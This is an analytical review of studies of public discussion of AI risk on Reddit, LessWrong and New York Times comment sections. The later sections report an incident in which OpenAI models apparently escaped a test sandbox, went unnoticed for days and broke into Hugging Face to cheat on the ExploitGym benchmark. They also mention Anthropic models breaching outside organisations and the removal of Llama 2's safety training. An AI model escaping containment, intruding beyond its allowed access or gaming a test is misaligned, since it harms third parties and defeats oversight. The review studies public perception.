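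### What "risk" and "trust" meant in the first year

In *The Evolving Meaning of Trust and Risk in Reddit Discourse about ChatGPT*, Gefen, Jabbari and colleagues (2024) compared word embeddings from Reddit discussions of ChatGPT in December 2022, January 2023 and January 2024. They measured which words were nearest to "ChatGPT", "risk" and "trust" in each month.

At first, the words near "ChatGPT" were ones people often use when adopting any new information technology. A year later, more of them concerned effects on society, and the words near "risk" had changed in a somewhat similar way. "Trust" was first near "privacy", "risk" and "security", but by January 2024 it had moved towards "vulnerability", "justice", "equity" and "fairness". Posters apparently began by asking whether a new product was safe to use, and over time asked more often whether it was fair to other people.

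The comparison has no baseline from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Earlier posts couldn't have mentioned ChatGPT, but people had long discussed the risks of AI and whether to trust it, and their posts would have shown whether concern with fairness was new. That concern may only have returned once the excitement over ChatGPT wore off.

The sample also covers only three months, and one of them, January 2024, represents the whole period after January 2023. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over copyright on 27 December 2023, and the dispute over "fair use" could by itself have brought words about fairness and justice into the January 2024 posts. The paper is five pages long, and its authors describe it as an early version of a larger analysis.

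Even a real change in vocabulary may be weak evidence of a change in reasoning. Miyazaki and colleagues compared tweets about AI from before and after ChatGPT's release. Excluding the names of AI tools, the most typical words before the release were "data", "technology", "datascience", "machine" and "bigdata". Afterwards they were "openai", "memecoins", "gpt", "gem" and "binance". Binance is a cryptocurrency exchange, and memecoins are cryptocurrencies based on jokes. The cryptocurrency terms probably appeared because people selling cryptocurrency had noticed the public's interest in AI, rather than because the people who had been discussing data changed their interests.

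Members of the same group later did the larger analysis. In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) collected 197,618 posts made on 39 subreddits from the day of ChatGPT's release to June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample, and a language model then labelled the rest. The language model classed 29 per cent of posts as expressing trust in generative AI, 28 per cent as expressing distrust and 7 per cent as expressing both. Distrust was more common than trust in the weeks after the launch, trust gained ground in mid-2023, and after that the lead changed repeatedly. Most people who gave a reason for either attitude cited their own experience of using AI.

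The counts for each kind of distrust are the most useful evidence of how people think AI would go wrong. The model, which could give each post several labels, applied "unreliability" to 46,955 posts and "incompetence" to 42,068. It applied "malevolence", the belief that AI has harmful or malicious intent, to only 5,662, about 8 per cent of the posts that expressed any distrust. Self-aware rebellion is the account that most clearly involves malice, so these subreddits can't have contained much of it, unless the model was very bad at recognising it.

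The codebook has seven kinds of distrust, and none clearly fits a machine that is competent, reliable and dangerous, so the low figure doesn't mean that few people feared disaster. Someone who expects an AI to wreck the world while faithfully carrying out an instruction thinks it is neither malicious nor incompetent. The codebook's "deception" label also mixes learned misbehaviour with ordinary error, because it covers both dishonest output and hallucination, in which a chatbot confidently states something false.

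The labels are also fragile. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.33, and the model did poorly on posts that expressed both attitudes. In the published version of the study, which Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* summarises, the sample has grown to more than 230,000 posts. Trust has risen to 31 per cent and distrust has fallen to 26 per cent, while the share expressing both has dropped from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. These figures moved without any change in people's attitudes, so monthly movements of two or three points deserve some suspicion.

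People may also be judging particular companies more than AI in general. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which measured sentiment towards chatbots around the release of new models, found that 38 per cent of posts were negative and 20 per cent positive. Sentiment towards OpenAI and Google moved from neutral towards negative. But between late 2023 and late 2025, negative posts about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, fell from 49 to 27 per cent, and positive ones rose from about 20 to 35 per cent. If people had simply become more or less afraid of AI, sentiment towards all three companies should have moved in the same direction.

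### Technology forums and general forums

In the first six months after the release, users of different subreddits had different concerns. Qi and colleagues drew their 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, but based most comparisons on the ten busiest, seven tech-centric and three non-tech. Members of r/technology and r/ArtificialInteligence focused on technical advances. Members of r/Futurology and r/wallstreetbets, a forum for speculative investors, were more interested in the effects on society, including job losses.

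Across the whole sample, the job topic had only 581 comments, compared with 1,488 for consciousness and intelligence. Comments on both topics were more often negative than positive, as were those on AI companies, art and the training of language models. Comments on using the models and on "The Potential Impact of AI on Society" were more often positive. The researchers quote two comments from the latter topic. One welcomes the use of AI to test drugs, but the other says that AI means "the end of reliably documented events", a clear case of gradual harm in which nobody can trust a recording any more.

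Some of the other printed comments resemble those in the Physics Forums thread. One writer argues that an AI trained to play chess can only play chess, just as a member there argued that a basketball robot wouldn't turn to nuclear war. Another expects people to move into managing AI's work, since employment is something "we invent and re-invent constantly".

"AI in Gaming and Strategy" was the dominant topic in r/wallstreetbets, possibly because the topic model grouped stock tips with discussions of games such as chess. The topic's keywords include "game", "play", "player" and "win", and investors on that forum routinely call a trade a "play".

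Qi and colleagues also compared the two groups' language using LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. They fitted the equation:

LIWC score = α₀ + α₁ × Tech + ε

Tech is 1 for a comment from a tech-centric subreddit and 0 otherwise, so α₁ is the average difference between the two groups, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Comments in tech-centric subreddits scored 0.173 higher on positive tone, with no clear difference in negative tone. They also scored 0.102 higher on negative emotion and 0.056 higher on positive emotion, though the last difference meets only the loosest of the paper's three significance thresholds. The researchers conclude from the higher scores on both kinds of emotion that tech-centric communities are more polarised.

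These differences are small. LIWC scores for tone and emotion are percentages of all words, so a difference of 0.102 means about one more word of negative emotion in every thousand. Higher averages for both positive and negative emotion also don't show polarisation. A forum whose members all write "I love it, but it scares me" would score high on both even though its members agree. To show polarisation, a study would need to find people clustered at opposite ends of opinion, with few in between.

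The comparison also depends heavily on one forum. In the tech-centric group, 6,797 of the 15,514 comments come from r/singularity, whose members look forward to or dread the moment when AI outgrows human control. The non-tech group has only 3,250 comments, and a fifth of them come from the well-informed readers of r/slatestarcodex.

In two of the paper's three non-tech forums, r/Futurology and r/slatestarcodex, negative comments about AI outnumbered positive ones. Only the investors were more positive than negative. The paper therefore doesn't really support the announcement by the University of Rochester, where the researchers work, that commenters in non-tech subreddits tended to see AI as a positive force. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, attributed the stronger feelings in technology forums to the commenters' personal knowledge, and pointed out that experts disagree just as sharply. He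 could be right, but the study didn't measure what commenters knew.

### Extinction and consciousness

No study appears to have compared arguments about existential risk on r/Futurology, r/singularity or any other part of Reddit before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *From Paperclips to Bombs* does this for the specialist forum LessWrong, comparing the year before the release with the year after. The closest equivalent for Reddit covers only the period starting a day after the release.

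In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from that subreddit, dated December 2022 to November 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns recurring features and describes each text with only a few of them, here four out of 128. A language model named the features, the researchers chose which to keep, and a language model then checked every post for those. The table gives the share of posts with each feature in January 2023 and in November 2025, or in April 2025 if the feature peaked then.

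| What the post is about | January 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about AI's future development or capabilities | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Effects on society, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Collapse of society and existential threats | 1.9% | 1.3% (April 2025) |
| Privacy | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| AI consciousness or sentience | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) |
| Attachment to AI or companionship with it | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) |
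| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% |

Posts about existential threats were rare at the start, and the fitted trend shows them falling by about 9 per cent over the period. This fall is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested (with 86 tests, a few will look significant by luck). The public warnings of spring 2023 therefore had no lasting effect on what people posted in r/ChatGPT, although a brief rise in such posts could have occurred without affecting the trend.

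Dai and colleagues describe the overall pattern as domestication, the process by which a strange technology becomes an ordinary household object. Users stopped speculating about where ChatGPT was heading and complained when it lost their conversations. They also point out that the posts reflect what users thought worth posting at the time. People may still have feared extinction without posting about it. Someone who expects AI to end badly might ask r/ChatGPT about a login problem and express that fear elsewhere.

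Discussion of AI consciousness bears directly on the idea of self-aware rebellion. Posts about it began to rise after July 2024, when OpenAI released a more natural voice mode, though there was no significant trend over the three years as a whole. Among posts about companionship, 6.2 per cent also discussed AI sentience, compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts. In sample posts that the researchers invented to resemble real ones, a user reports that the chatbot seemed to discover self-awareness and said it cared. Some people on r/ChatGPT thought they had met a sentient machine and liked it, whereas people in the Physics Forums thread had discussed such machines as possible enemies.

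Others saw this as a danger in itself. Among posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share about the psychological effects of chatbots on people rose from 1 per cent in January 2023 to 24 per cent in November 2025. The harm in question is gradual and comes from dependence on chatbots, which hardly anyone could have experienced before 2022. There were few such posts, however, because people were using those words less and less. The subject remained minor on the subreddit as a whole.

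Changes in r/ChatGPT's discussions also reflect changes in who was posting. The 89,346 people in the sample wrote an average of 1.5 posts each, and on a typical day about half the posts came from people who had not posted there before. So a few very active users didn't create the trends, but hardly any of the data can show whether one person's views changed.

There is even less evidence from other sites. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) matched keywords from YouTube videos about AI with the number of views, likes and comments. Videos on ethical controversies drew many comments, and viewers seemed fascinated by the idea of conscious AI. But comment counts don't show what people argued, and nobody seems to have tracked arguments about AI risk in YouTube comments from before 2022 to after it.

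*Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) analysed how people on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, responded to AI projects that developers had published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The responses were neutral on the whole, with more positive feedback than negative. People who click on an announcement of a new coding tool mostly want to know whether it is any good, so these responses are very weak evidence of whether programmers on the site feared AI.

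### Which posts were angriest in early 2026

The most recent of the five studies covers the shortest period, from 29 January to 1 March 2026. An independent analyst searched all of Reddit for posts from those weeks using 40 search terms and found 7,178, then removed off-topic communities, which left 6,374. A program grouped posts with similar embeddings, and the analyst reviewed the groups by hand and could make sense of 23 of them. Another program scored the sentiment of each post.

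Even the largest group held only about a tenth of the posts, and the subjects ranged from regulation and technical safety to whether an AI could be a person. The most negative groups were about AI replacing jobs, large amounts of machine-made content, the misuse of AI in schools, the displacement of creative workers and broken trust in particular AI companies. Posts about business adoption, national progress in AI and regulation were close to neutral or slightly positive. The analyst concluded that Reddit users' most prominent concerns were immediate ones they had experienced, and were not primarily existential.

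People were certainly angry about these things, but the search terms greatly affected which subjects appeared at all. One term was "AI replace jobs", so the search was bound to find people worried about that. Others included "AI safety", "AI alignment", "EU AI Act" and "red teaming LLM" (attacking a language model to find its weaknesses). Someone who fears a machine uprising but has never heard of alignment might use none of these phrases. The search would more readily find people who discuss existential risk in professional language, and professionals tend to write calmly.

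A sentiment score measures how a post sounds, not how bad an outcome its writer expects. A calm post that puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten would probably score closer to neutral than a furious one about a boss who replaced a team with a chatbot. Extinction could therefore be the greatest fear on Reddit without appearing among the most negative groups.

Distrust of AI companies isn't always about danger either. The posts the analyst found included complaints about GPT-4o, which many people had become attached to. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the following week's posts on r/ChatGPT were complaints about the new version, the removal of the old one or lost conversations. They labelled some of these complaints "dissatisfaction with 4o removal and loss of control". In AI safety, loss of control means that people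 can no longer restrain an AI, but here it meant that customers could no longer choose which one they talked to. Someone who feels betrayed by OpenAI over this isn't necessarily accusing it of building something reckless.

The 23 groups also separate complaints that a broader count would merge. Some posts about work expressed fear that AI would replace labour across the economy, while others complained about applying for jobs and the pressure on people's CVs. Only the first kind resembles the fear of complete automation that Fodor and Boncz found fading after 2022. Finding out whether that fear had returned by 2026 would require running the same 40 searches on posts from earlier years.

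## LessWrong as a comparison: a specialist forum before and after ChatGPT

Members of LessWrong, a forum that the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, had argued about AI risk for more than a decade when ChatGPT came out. The subject was already established there when Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of early ideas about it. According to the timeline, the mathematician John von Neumann came close in 1949 to describing machines that build ever more capable machines.

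LessWrong is a useful contrast with lay communities because its users were already discussing AI risk before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT changed lay discussion mainly by introducing people to the topic, discussion on LessWrong should have changed little. But it should have changed too if ChatGPT mattered because everyone could now examine a working system.

LessWrong is a specialist forum more because of what its members have read than because of what they do for a living. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, which compares the forum's posts before and after ChatGPT's release, cites a 2023 survey of 558 users. More than half worked or studied in computing, but only about 16 per cent in AI. Three-quarters had known the community for at least two years, which means they found it before ChatGPT came out.

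### How the researchers sorted the posts

The study, which David Harket posted on LessWrong, covers posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, a year on either side of ChatGPT's release. The dataset contained 884 posts after cleaning.

To choose what to read first, the researchers used BERTopic, the topic model that Qi and colleagues used on Reddit. It found 108 topics, and they picked two whose activity seemed to shift around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They read 20 popular posts and comments from these topics, then studied six posts closely. In one topic, the keyword "actor" mostly came from "bad actor", meaning a person who uses a language model to do harm. The researchers had expected it to refer to AI systems acting for themselves.

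From this reading, they defined two kinds of risk. In abstract risk, the AI itself is the danger, usually a future system that causes a sudden catastrophe. Their main example is a post arguing that most plans for achieving a hugely ambitious technological goal would kill everyone if a machine carried them out. The post calls it a misconception that the danger depends on self-awareness, a question that a member of Physics Forums had also raised.

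Tangible risk is danger from current systems, mostly from people misusing them. The main example is a first-hand report of spending less than $200 to strip the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, an AI model that anyone can download.

Tangible risk is therefore close to human misuse, one of the six accounts of failure. Abstract risk includes literal obedience, and self-aware rebellion would belong there too. Learned misbehaviour fits neither category well. When Bing's chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the problem was the AI itself, as in abstract risk, but the AI was a current product, as in tangible risk.

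Next, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk. One for abstract risk was "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips", a version of the stamp-collector thought experiment. One for tangible risk was "ChatGPT can be jailbroken to generate harmful content and bypass safety protocols." (To jailbreak a chatbot is to trick it into breaking its own rules.) A program turned the sentences and the posts into embeddings, splitting long posts into pieces and averaging the results. It then gave each post a score for each kind of risk, using cosine similarity:

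score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest example sentence + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32

Each post counted as tangible or abstract depending on which risk score was higher. Its "tangible lean" was the tangible score minus the abstract score, which could range from −1 to +1. For instance, a post that scored 0.42 for tangible risk and 0.36 for abstract risk would count as tangible, with a lean of +0.06.

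To check the program, three people each classified the same 40 posts, then discussed them and agreed on an answer for each. The program matched their answers on 34 posts (85 per cent). That is respectable, since any two of the coders agreed on only 80 per cent of posts on average before the discussion. They often disagreed because a post dealt with both kinds of risk. Because the test was small, the program's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 93 per cent.

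### What changed

The share of tangible posts on LessWrong rose from 28.5 per cent in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5 per cent in the year after. This resembles Reddit users' focus on present harms, though LessWrong's tangible posts were about things like malware and weapons rather than lost jobs.

Most LessWrong posts were still about abstract risk. Their share fell from 71.5 to 60.5 per cent, but their number rose if the total number of posts grew by more than about 18 per cent. The balance of attention changed, but the figures don't show that anyone stopped believing the older arguments.

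The researchers also used a stricter measure, dropping every post whose winning score was below 0.35, which left 55 per cent of the posts. Among these, the average tangible lean rose by 0.044 from the earlier year to the later one. This gives a Cohen's d of 0.41, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual posts vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from the later year would lean further towards tangible risk than a random post from the earlier year about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if nothing had changed. For GPT-4's release the d was 0.29, or about 58 times in 100.

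By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The researchers call 0.41 "medium-to-large", but on this scale it falls between small and medium.

The stricter measure is also less strict than it sounds. The researchers treat the winning score as the program's confidence, but it measures only how closely a post resembles the example sentences, not how clearly one category beat the other. A post that scored 0.50 and 0.49 on its top two categories would stay in despite the near tie, while one that scored 0.30 and 0.10 would drop out. To support using a threshold, the researchers report that half of the misclassified posts had confidence below 0.25, but that is only three posts, since the program got six of the 40 wrong.

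### Whether new words could explain the result

The example sentence about jailbreaking names ChatGPT, a name nobody could have used before the product existed. A post from 2023 could therefore score higher for tangible risk than a post from 2021 that made the same argument. For example, the 2021 post might say that a superintelligent AI would resist being switched off, and the 2023 post might say the same of a superintelligent successor to ChatGPT. Both arguments are abstract, but the second shares a distinctive word with a tangible example. The formula increases this effect because 70 per cent of the score depends on the single closest sentence.

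This objection applies to any classifier that measures similarity to example sentences, if the examples contain words that became common between the two periods.

The check by hand partly addresses this concern. The coders read the posts for their meaning, so the program couldn't have matched them so often if it were only detecting product names. However, the 85 per cent figure covers both periods together. If most of the errors were abstract posts from 2023 that the program labelled tangible, they could account for much of an 11-point rise, and the overall accuracy would still be 85 per cent.

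*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* also compared the roles that AI played in sentences from news coverage, such as a topic of research, an agent or a creator. Few of these roles became significantly more or less common after ChatGPT's release, and comparing sentences about "AI" with sentences about "ChatGPT" was more revealing. Pooling the two words would have shown a change partly because journalists had a new thing to write about, which could be mistaken for a change in ideas.

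The simplest test for LessWrong would be to remove product names from both the posts and the example sentences, then run the program again. A better classifier would also allow a post to belong to both categories. *Why They Disagree* used language models to identify each conclusion a speaker reached about AI risk and assign it one or more topics. Of 1,943 conclusions, 1,047 received at least two. That method would correctly classify a post as both tangible and abstract if it treated jailbreaks as evidence that nobody could control a superintelligence. Harket's group acknowledged that newer language models would probably do better than the one they had tried, but lacked the hardware to run them.

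*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) gives the result some support, using a different method. It sorted Swedish articles about AI by whether their core argument concerned short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. From January 2023, articles on short-term risk increased sharply and articles on long-term risk more modestly. Short-term risk isn't quite the same as tangible risk, and Swedish article writers are a different group from LessWrong posters. But the similar pattern makes it more likely that LessWrong's shift was partly real, even if new vocabulary exaggerated its size.

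### Whether ChatGPT started it

The separate figure for GPT-4 adds very little. The study's data end in November 2023, and the two comparisons differ only in how they classify posts from the three and a half months between the releases, which count as "after" ChatGPT but "before" GPT-4.

The data are compatible with GPT-4 having had no effect. If the only change had been a single jump on the day ChatGPT came out, and members had posted at a steady rate, splitting the same two years at GPT-4's release would still have produced a d of about 0.32, close to the measured 0.29. This is because most of the earlier posts would have come from before the jump and all of the later ones from after it.

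It is also unclear whether the shift began with ChatGPT. The researchers' monthly graph shows the tangible lean rising before the release, which they attribute to monthly averaging. Averaging could blur the starting date by a few weeks, but comparing one whole year with the next can't rule out a rise that was already under way.

The year before ChatGPT's release was already unusual on LessWrong. In early October 2022, a member of the site's team posted *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022). No main topic had accounted for more than 30 per cent of posts in 2021, but from April 2022 posts about AI increased so fast that they often filled nearly the whole front page. The team member thought several things had happened at once: Yudkowsky had published two bleak posts about humanity's chances, Google had announced the language model PaLM, OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, and recruitment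 programmes had begun to produce full-time alignment researchers.

On Hacker News, by contrast, the big jump in AI stories came after ChatGPT's release. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports that the site's top posts included 89 AI stories in the last quarter of 2022 and 174 in the first quarter of 2023. LessWrong's members had responded to the research announcements and to one another months earlier.

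Yudkowsky's posts were about AI itself killing everyone, an abstract risk. If many members spent the rest of 2022 responding to them, the year before ChatGPT would contain more abstract posts than usual, and part of the later rise in tangible posts would be a return to the ordinary mix. Posts from 2019 to 2021 would show whether that happened, but the study doesn't include them.

### Whether the same people were writing

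Harket's group concluded that the community had collectively rebalanced its attention, which implies that existing members changed what they wrote about. But a change in who was posting could produce the same figures, and there is good evidence that the forum's membership was changing.

In April 2023 the site's team wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many new users seemed more interested in discussing AI than in the forum's standards of argument. The trend was a few years old but had become "much more extreme in the past few months". Some newcomers had read an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* magazine and came to the site to call its members doomsday cultists. One user described newcomers who asked how a computer could do any harm when "we can just unplug it", a reassurance that members of Physics Forums had also offered in 2022.

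Lay arguments reached LessWrong after ChatGPT, but many of them are probably missing from the posts that the researchers counted. The forum's team planned to hide new users' comments until a moderator had approved them, and a moderator advised anyone writing about AI to learn the basics first, including instrumental convergence. The newcomers who got through may have raised the tangible share if a chatbot had brought them there, or lowered it if they had studied the older arguments to be accepted.

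Other people were drifting away. In the October 2022 discussion, a rural member with no technical background wrote that talk of AI caused them severe anxiety and that hiding the topic hadn't been enough. They were close to blocking the whole site.

The forum's own surveys are too small to measure the turnover. The survey in *2022 Survey Results* had 186 respondents, a third as many as the next year's, and respondents to both were self-selected.

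The number of forum authors the study counts as writing about both kinds of risk depends almost entirely on the confidence threshold. The overlap was 94 per cent at low thresholds, but 2.3 per cent among the posts that most closely resembled the example sentences. The researchers take the high figure as evidence that the forum had not split into two camps.

Neither figure is much use for this purpose. At a low threshold, many posts are assigned to a category by a tiny margin, so somebody who writes two similar posts may end up in both categories. At a high threshold, few posts remain, and an author with only one left can't appear in both. The 94 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the study's other numbers. At most 39.5 per cent of the 884 posts, or 349, were tangible, while the full collection had 454 authors. Unless many posts had several authors, no more than about 80 per cent of the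 authors could have written a tangible post. The figure presumably covers a smaller group, such as frequent posters, or counts some posts in both categories.

Even a reliable overlap figure wouldn't show whether individuals changed. The researchers have the authors' names and the dates, so they could fairly easily follow the same people from one year to the next.

### After November 2023

Nobody appears to have published a critique of the study or extended it beyond 2023. *AI Discourse Analyzed*, a project from November 2025, collected material from LessWrong and several other sites, then used AI to find the main disagreements in a hand-picked set of writings about where AI is heading. The disagreements were about the pace of progress, the primary existential risk, the economy, geopolitics and how hard alignment is. This list suggests that writers on AI were still arguing about which existential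 risk matters most, but there is no way to tell whether the balance of opinion had changed without an earlier list for comparison.

An undated exchange on LessWrong concerns the same two categories as the study. In a reply to *LLMs have almost completely negated the original reasons people had to believe*, a post about whether language models have undercut the case for AI risk, one member accepted that people could wipe out humanity through nuclear war or biological terrorism. But the member argued that AI safety's central claim is that AI is more likely than people to do this, which examples of misuse don't settle.

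Anyone who extends the study will also have to deal with machine-written posts. *Raemon's Shortform* describes a stream of submissions to LessWrong that look machine-written, often with a chatbot role-playing as an AI that has become aware. Raemon, who helps run the site, suspected that chatbots were sending the submitters there, spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material, and found that they all suggested LessWrong.

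## Reader comments on New York Times articles in 2026

People who comment on newspaper articles usually come for the news, and many have never visited a forum about AI. In the summer of 2026, New York Times readers discussed the news that OpenAI's models had broken into another company during a test. A few weeks after the break-in, the newspaper ran a guest essay on the danger of AI by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An independent analyst had Claude Fable, an Anthropic language model, sort readers' comments on the news coverage by theme, and later those on the essay.

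### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 it reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, but it didn't know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company was testing the models when they escaped their sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely, and compromised part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. The system had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

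OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack computers. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the models' task was to score as highly as possible on ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws under controlled conditions. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says the models got onto the internet through flaws OpenAI's staff hadn't spotted. The models went unnoticed for days and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own systems and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations.

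Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI smarter than people. In an interview for the same article, he called the break-in "GPT's first felony", because the models had committed crimes on their own initiative. The damage was fairly small, but Soares was worried because the models had taken a resource that helped with their task. This time it was internet access, but he thought later systems might take energy, computing power or the help of people who trusted them. He thinks the problem can be solved, given time, and wants a global agreement to slow AI development.

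In his August essay, Soares argued that recent events should alarm even people who had never worried about AI. The newsletter Against Moloch recommended it as an explanation of why the incident was a big deal. The Spanish version on a Venezuelan news site, *Si no te preocupaba la IA, el momento ha llegado* (Soares, 2026), opens by addressing whatever reasons people once had for doubting the dangers.

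### What readers upvoted

For the essay, the analysis covers all 199 comments with at least two upvotes, which received 4,372 upvotes in total. Claude Fable sorted the comments into 28 themes and a leftover group, putting each comment in only one. The table shows 16 of the themes.

| Theme | Upvotes | Comments | Upvotes per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and greed will keep the race going | 547 | 8 | 68 |
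| Soares is right: slow down and regulate | 456 | 12 | 38 |
| AI learned its bad behaviour from people | 358 | 7 | 51 |
| Governments are ignorant, captured or asleep | 323 | 7 | 46 |
| AI enriches tech oligarchs at everyone else's expense | 284 | 14 | 20 |
| Treat the break-ins as crimes and punish the companies | 279 | 9 | 31 |
| Private laboratories are building weapons without oversight | 263 | 3 | 88 |
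| Loss of control may be near | 246 | 11 | 22 |
| AI is not an agent and wants nothing | 200 | 16 | 13 |
| The damage is already here: fraud, errors, worse services | 159 | 8 | 20 |
| The alarm is itself a product | 152 | 8 | 19 |
| Comparisons with science fiction and literature | 125 | 8 | 16 |
| A global stop is impossible | 114 | 11 | 10 |
| Whether AI "really" thinks is beside the point | 100 | 4 | 25 |
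| Off switches and sealed systems | 72 | 6 | 12 |
| The threat is overblown | 13 | 4 | 3 |

The most popular theme, with 12.5 per cent of the upvotes, was that money and greed will keep the race going whatever anyone warns. Readers who wrote this didn't dispute that AI is dangerous. Others thought a worldwide stop was impossible because each side would fear that the other was cheating. Together these two themes received 661 upvotes, compared with 456 for slowing down. Among the most upvoted comments, the main disagreement with Soares was about whether his remedy could work.

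Many readers blamed reckless makers, one of the six accounts of failure. The themes about greed, oligarchs and unsupervised laboratories contain only 25 comments, but those comments received a quarter of the upvotes. Readers who wrote about unsupervised laboratories compared AI companies to "hundreds of privately owned Los Alamos", a reference to the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

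Learned misbehaviour came third, with 358 upvotes for the view that AI picked up deception from the people who made it and the data it was trained on. Members of Physics Forums had only touched on this idea in 2022. The explanation may be wrong for this incident, because a system can learn to cheat if cheating earns it a high score in training, even if its training data contained no examples of cheating.

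Two older ways of arguing about AI attracted much less support. Comments that framed AI through fiction, such as HAL and Skynet, got 125 upvotes (2.9 per cent), and comments about unplugging or isolating AI got 72 (1.6 per cent). Some of the readers who discussed unplugging or isolating AI doubted that it would still work, with good reason, because OpenAI's models had been loose for days before anyone noticed.

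The figure for fiction probably understates how often readers made comparisons. Claude Fable could give each comment only one theme, so a comment that mentioned Skynet while complaining about greed would count under greed. It put the Los Alamos comparison under a different theme.

Comments expressing alarm about losing control of AI ranked eighth, with 246 upvotes. In the earlier analysis of comments on the news coverage, existential alarm was the most upvoted theme, although the article wasn't mainly about existential risk. Readers who shared Soares's fears probably wrote about what to do next, and Claude Fable filed their comments under slowing down or greed. That seems more likely than an essay arguing for alarm making readers less alarmed. The themes also came from separate runs, so "alarm" may not cover the same kinds of comments in both.

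The analyst concluded that, at least among the newspaper's left-leaning readers, existential risk is now well within the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme. The upvotes support this, but they don't measure how many readers expect extinction, since someone can upvote a warning about losing control of AI without expecting everyone to die.

### Counting comments instead of upvotes

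The ranking changes if each comment counts once. "AI is not an agent" moves from ninth to first, with 16 comments, or 8 per cent of the total. The theme of oligarchs is second with 14 comments, and the theme of slowing down is third with 12. The greed theme drops from first to seventh, tied with the view that the alarm is a product. The comparison with Los Alamos falls furthest, from seventh to joint 24th, because only three people wrote about unsupervised laboratories.

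Neither ranking is the correct one. Counting comments shows what people took the trouble to write, and counting upvotes shows what other readers approved of. But upvotes can depend on a handful of popular comments. The three about laboratories averaged 88 upvotes each, so at least one of them had 88 or more, which is more than some themes received in total. Early comments also have longer to collect upvotes, and a good joke about Congress may earn them from people with no particular view on AI. (Claude Fable noted frequent jabs at Congress and President Trump under the theme of government failure.)

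The ranking by comments depends on how the comments are divided into themes. Another coder might have merged the complaints about oligarchs with those about unsupervised laboratories, because the two are similar. The merged theme would have 17 comments, one more than "AI is not an agent". Merging the greed theme with the view that a global stop is impossible would produce a theme with 19 comments and 661 upvotes, which would rank first by both comments and upvotes.

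"AI is not an agent" was the most common argument, but comments making it averaged about 13 upvotes, compared with 22 for all comments. Readers who held this view were keen to say so but persuaded or pleased relatively few others.

### "It's not an agent"

Some commenters said that AI doesn't understand or want anything, that people had configured the system that broke in, and that talk of machines with intentions is misleading. Some experts agreed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". Khlaaf, quoted by Common Dreams, said people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, on a task the AI "was directed and given access to do". A reward function scores a system's behaviour, and a faulty one gives high scores for the wrong thing. In *Are We at War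 with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport likewise called the explanation for the supposed swarm of AI agents "relatively mundane".

A longer version appears in the essay *No Malice In It, No Mind In It Either*, excerpted in oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026). It argues that every eerie remark the models made was something a person had once said in a similar conversation, and that the models made an enormous number of blind attempts at machine speed, one of which happened to work. The same page quotes the science fiction writer Charlie Stross on why people still see a mind in the models. He thinks evolution taught us to look for intentions behind events, as when lion droppings suggest a lion, and that we do the same with text.

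Someone could accept all of this and still be frightened, because even a blind search can get into another company's live systems. Four commenters replied along these lines, saying that the capabilities and dangers are real whatever is or isn't going on inside the AI. Their comments averaged 25 upvotes, about twice as many as the comments they answered. A member of Physics Forums had made the same reply before ChatGPT was released, asking whether it matters if the robots are self-aware.

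Khlaaf's diagnosis isn't very reassuring either. If a system enters someone else's servers to get a high score because the scoring rule didn't penalise that, it is obeying its instructions literally, a problem AI safety researchers have worried about for decades. A few commenters read the incident this way and compared it to the thought experiment about a machine that makes paper clips regardless of the harm it causes.

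The argument is much better as a point about responsibility. OpenAI chose to test its models on attacking computers, and it built the sandbox that failed. Calling the AI a rogue makes this easier to forget. Readers who wanted to jail chief executives or impose huge fines presumably remembered it, and someone who thinks AI wants nothing has good reason to agree with them.

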